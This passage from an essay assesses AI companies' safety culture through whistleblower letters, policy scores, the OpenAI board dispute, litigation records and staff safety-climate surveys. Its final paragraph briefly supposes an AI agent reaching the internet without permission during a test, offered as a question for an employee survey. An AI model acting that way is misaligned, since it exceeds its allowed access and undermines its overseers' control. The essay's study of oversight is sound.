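In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent people from criticizing them over risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Their choice suggests they did not expect OpenAI to welcome the letter, though they may have been overcautious.

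Far more people signed the July 2026 letter about controlling the pace of AI development, but it is weaker evidence of whether staff can criticise their employers, because the signatories directed their request to the American government. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had by then endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, so their employees could sign without contradicting company policy. The letter does show that concern about the pace of AI was common among the people building it.

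Other departing employees have made more general criticisms. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, wrote in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026, wrote in his farewell letter that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no examples, so his letter is weak evidence against Anthropic, but readers who take Leike's general remarks about OpenAI seriously should take Sharma's seriously too.

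### Whistleblowing policies and the treatment of staff

The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, including whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy protects people who report breaches of a safety framework. It separately listed cases in which companies had reportedly mistreated or silenced staff.

| Company | Policy score (out of 10) | Reported treatment of staff |
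|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | No recent retaliation case known |
| Google | 5.6 | An engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work, which Google disputes |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Fired an executive who had opposed an erotica feature in ChatGPT, citing sexual discrimination |
| Meta | 4.7 | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| xAI | 1.0 | No retaliation case listed, but staff leaked documents about a project that recorded their faces |
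| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 | No cases known |

Meta's case shows why the average score can mislead. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, wrote a critical memoir, and Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that forbids her from promoting it or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta's overall score is not far below OpenAI's, but it scored zero on whether it exempts safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements. That item gave a better idea of how Meta treats critics than the overall score did.

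The other cases are less clear. Ryan Beiermeister, the executive OpenAI fired, denied the discrimination allegation, and outsiders can't tell whether her opposition to the erotica feature influenced the firing. A British tribunal rejected a Google sales employee's claim that managers had retaliated against her for reporting a colleague. These cases are evidence of how companies treat difficult employees in general, but none concerned a dangerous test result, and a company might tolerate complaints about safety tests better than complaints about its customers or managers.

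DeepSeek and Z.ai have no published policy and no known cases. Their staff may have nothing to report, but they may also have no safe way to report it. A lack of known cases is more reassuring at a company where employees could easily have complained.

None of the nine companies earned any points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by tracking how many reports it receives, how long investigations take or whether people who report face retaliation. Microsoft and Siemens publish some statistics on whistleblowing, so an AI company could do so without identifying anyone.

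Publishing a whistleblowing policy has become weaker evidence of a lab's safety culture. When the Future of Life Institute assessed seven companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy. OpenAI also had the best-known scandal over silencing staff, so it may have published the policy to repair its reputation. Anthropic has since published a policy too. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

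### People who leave and people who stay

People who resign over safety probably disagreed with the company more than their colleagues did, and some have a new employer, a book or a campaign to promote. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Leike can describe how OpenAI treated his team in early 2024, but he has no inside knowledge of how it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Employees who stay know more about current practice but have more to lose. Their shares may be worth millions, they are bound by confidentiality agreements, and many joined because they believed in the company. Resignations also change the mix of opinions among the remaining staff. If 30 of 100 researchers are worried about safety and 20 of them leave, the worried share falls from 30% to 12.5%, even though nothing at the company has improved.

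Testimony from either group is most useful when it describes a particular event, other people independently confirm it, and the speaker loses something by giving it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign meets the last condition very well. A current employee's praise for the company's safety work meets none of these conditions unless it includes details that someone else can check.

### The OpenAI board's dispute with Altman

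On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed its decision, and Altman returned within five days. The threat is evidence that employees wanted him back, but they also had a financial reason to want this, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

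Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. The second accusation matters more for safety culture, because directors can't oversee safety procedures if the chief executive misdescribes them.

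OpenAI had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The lawyers' conclusion deserves weight because they interviewed many of the people involved and reviewed over 30,000 documents. But OpenAI has never published their full report, so outsiders can't see what they found about the accusations Toner later made.

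Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's internal safety board. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer said he had never told Altman that. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyer, but if the account is accurate, he gave a false reason for skipping a safety review, and no essay or launch post would have revealed it.

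### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The lawsuit made some of the earlier dispute public. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever, who had also voted to remove Altman, confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". This corroborates the board's claim that its concern was Altman's candour. But Sutskever also testified that much of his evidence had come from Murati and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. His testimony and hers are therefore not two independent sources.

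The court also released parts of Brockman's private diary. In 2017, while the founders were considering a for-profit company, he wrote that if they professed commitment to the nonprofit and converted three months later, "it was a lie". The diary is better evidence of what he was thinking than a press release because he wasn't writing for the public, though a diary can also record passing doubts. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control.

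On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Jurors did not weigh the merits of the case, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains, so the verdict does not establish whether the accusations against OpenAI's leaders are true. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) judged that both sides had been damaged.

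### How litigation selects the evidence

The claims in a lawsuit determine which documents the lawyers can demand. Musk's case against OpenAI was about charitable donations and control of the company, so safety records became public mainly when they helped one side attack the other's honesty. Each side showed the court the most damaging material it could find and had no reason to present a typical week at OpenAI. Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes Musk's claim that Altman "stole a charity" and OpenAI's description of the lawsuit as "a case of sour grapes".

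Testifying under oath makes lying riskier, but only when someone can prove the lie. A witness who says he doesn't remember takes very little risk. Judges also allow companies to withhold legal advice and trade secrets, and many disputes settle before the most revealing documents become public.

Some companies also look worse simply because somebody sued them. The public has seen diaries and board memos from OpenAI because one of its founders fell out with the others and could afford years of litigation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have equally embarrassing records of arguments about safety. If outsiders compare OpenAI's private messages with Anthropic's published essays, OpenAI will look worse whether or not it is the more careless company.

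Authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train Claude, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. His ruling quotes Dario Amodei on the "legal/practice/business slog" that Anthropic avoided by not buying them. Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a pirated library was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A company could cut corners on copyright but not on safety. Still, the record shows Anthropic choosing the faster option over an important legal constraint, which readers of Amodei's essays might not have expected.

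### Asking the staff directly

Other industries study safety culture more directly, through safety-climate surveys. Employees anonymously answer questions such as whether their supervisor ignores the rules when work falls behind schedule. Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, developed an early version for 20 factories in 1980. In a later study, he surveyed 53 work groups at one manufacturing company and then recorded minor injuries for five months. Groups that thought their supervisors took safety more seriously had fewer injuries.

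An accident can change people's opinions, so the order of events matters. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), in which Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined earlier studies, found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted future injuries. The predictions were weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Among the topics surveyed, employees' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

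In a study of 91 American hospitals, Sara Singer and colleagues (2009) found that hospitals where front-line staff described a better safety climate had fewer avoidable complications, such as bedsores and infections. Senior managers' opinions of the climate did not predict complications. If AI companies are similar, a survey of the engineers who run the tests would be more informative than an interview with the chief executive.

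Employee surveys have also shown warning signs before disasters. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed more than 1,000 workers at BP's Texas City refinery told the company they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die that day. An explosion killed 15 people there two months later. The public learned about the survey because federal investigators obtained it. This is another case chosen with hindsight, but the workers' answers were far more alarming than BP's public statements at the time.

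No AI developer appears to have published a survey of this kind. The Future of Life Institute recommends an anonymous survey, with at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its 2026 index cites none from the nine companies. Some companies may run such surveys privately, as many large employers do.

If a company did publish a staff survey, readers would need to know the response rate, the results for each team and how the replies were collected. If only half the staff replied and 80% of them agreed, the true level of agreement could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A company-wide average could also hide fear in the testing team if thousands of salespeople were content. Once a good score became valuable to the company, managers might press their teams to answer favourably, so an outside organisation would need to collect the replies and keep them anonymous.

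Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, could run the survey. They could ask employees, for example, whether they would know whom to tell if they saw an agent reach the internet without permission, and whether they would expect that person to stop the test. The evaluators could then compare each team's answers with how quickly it reported problems over the following months.
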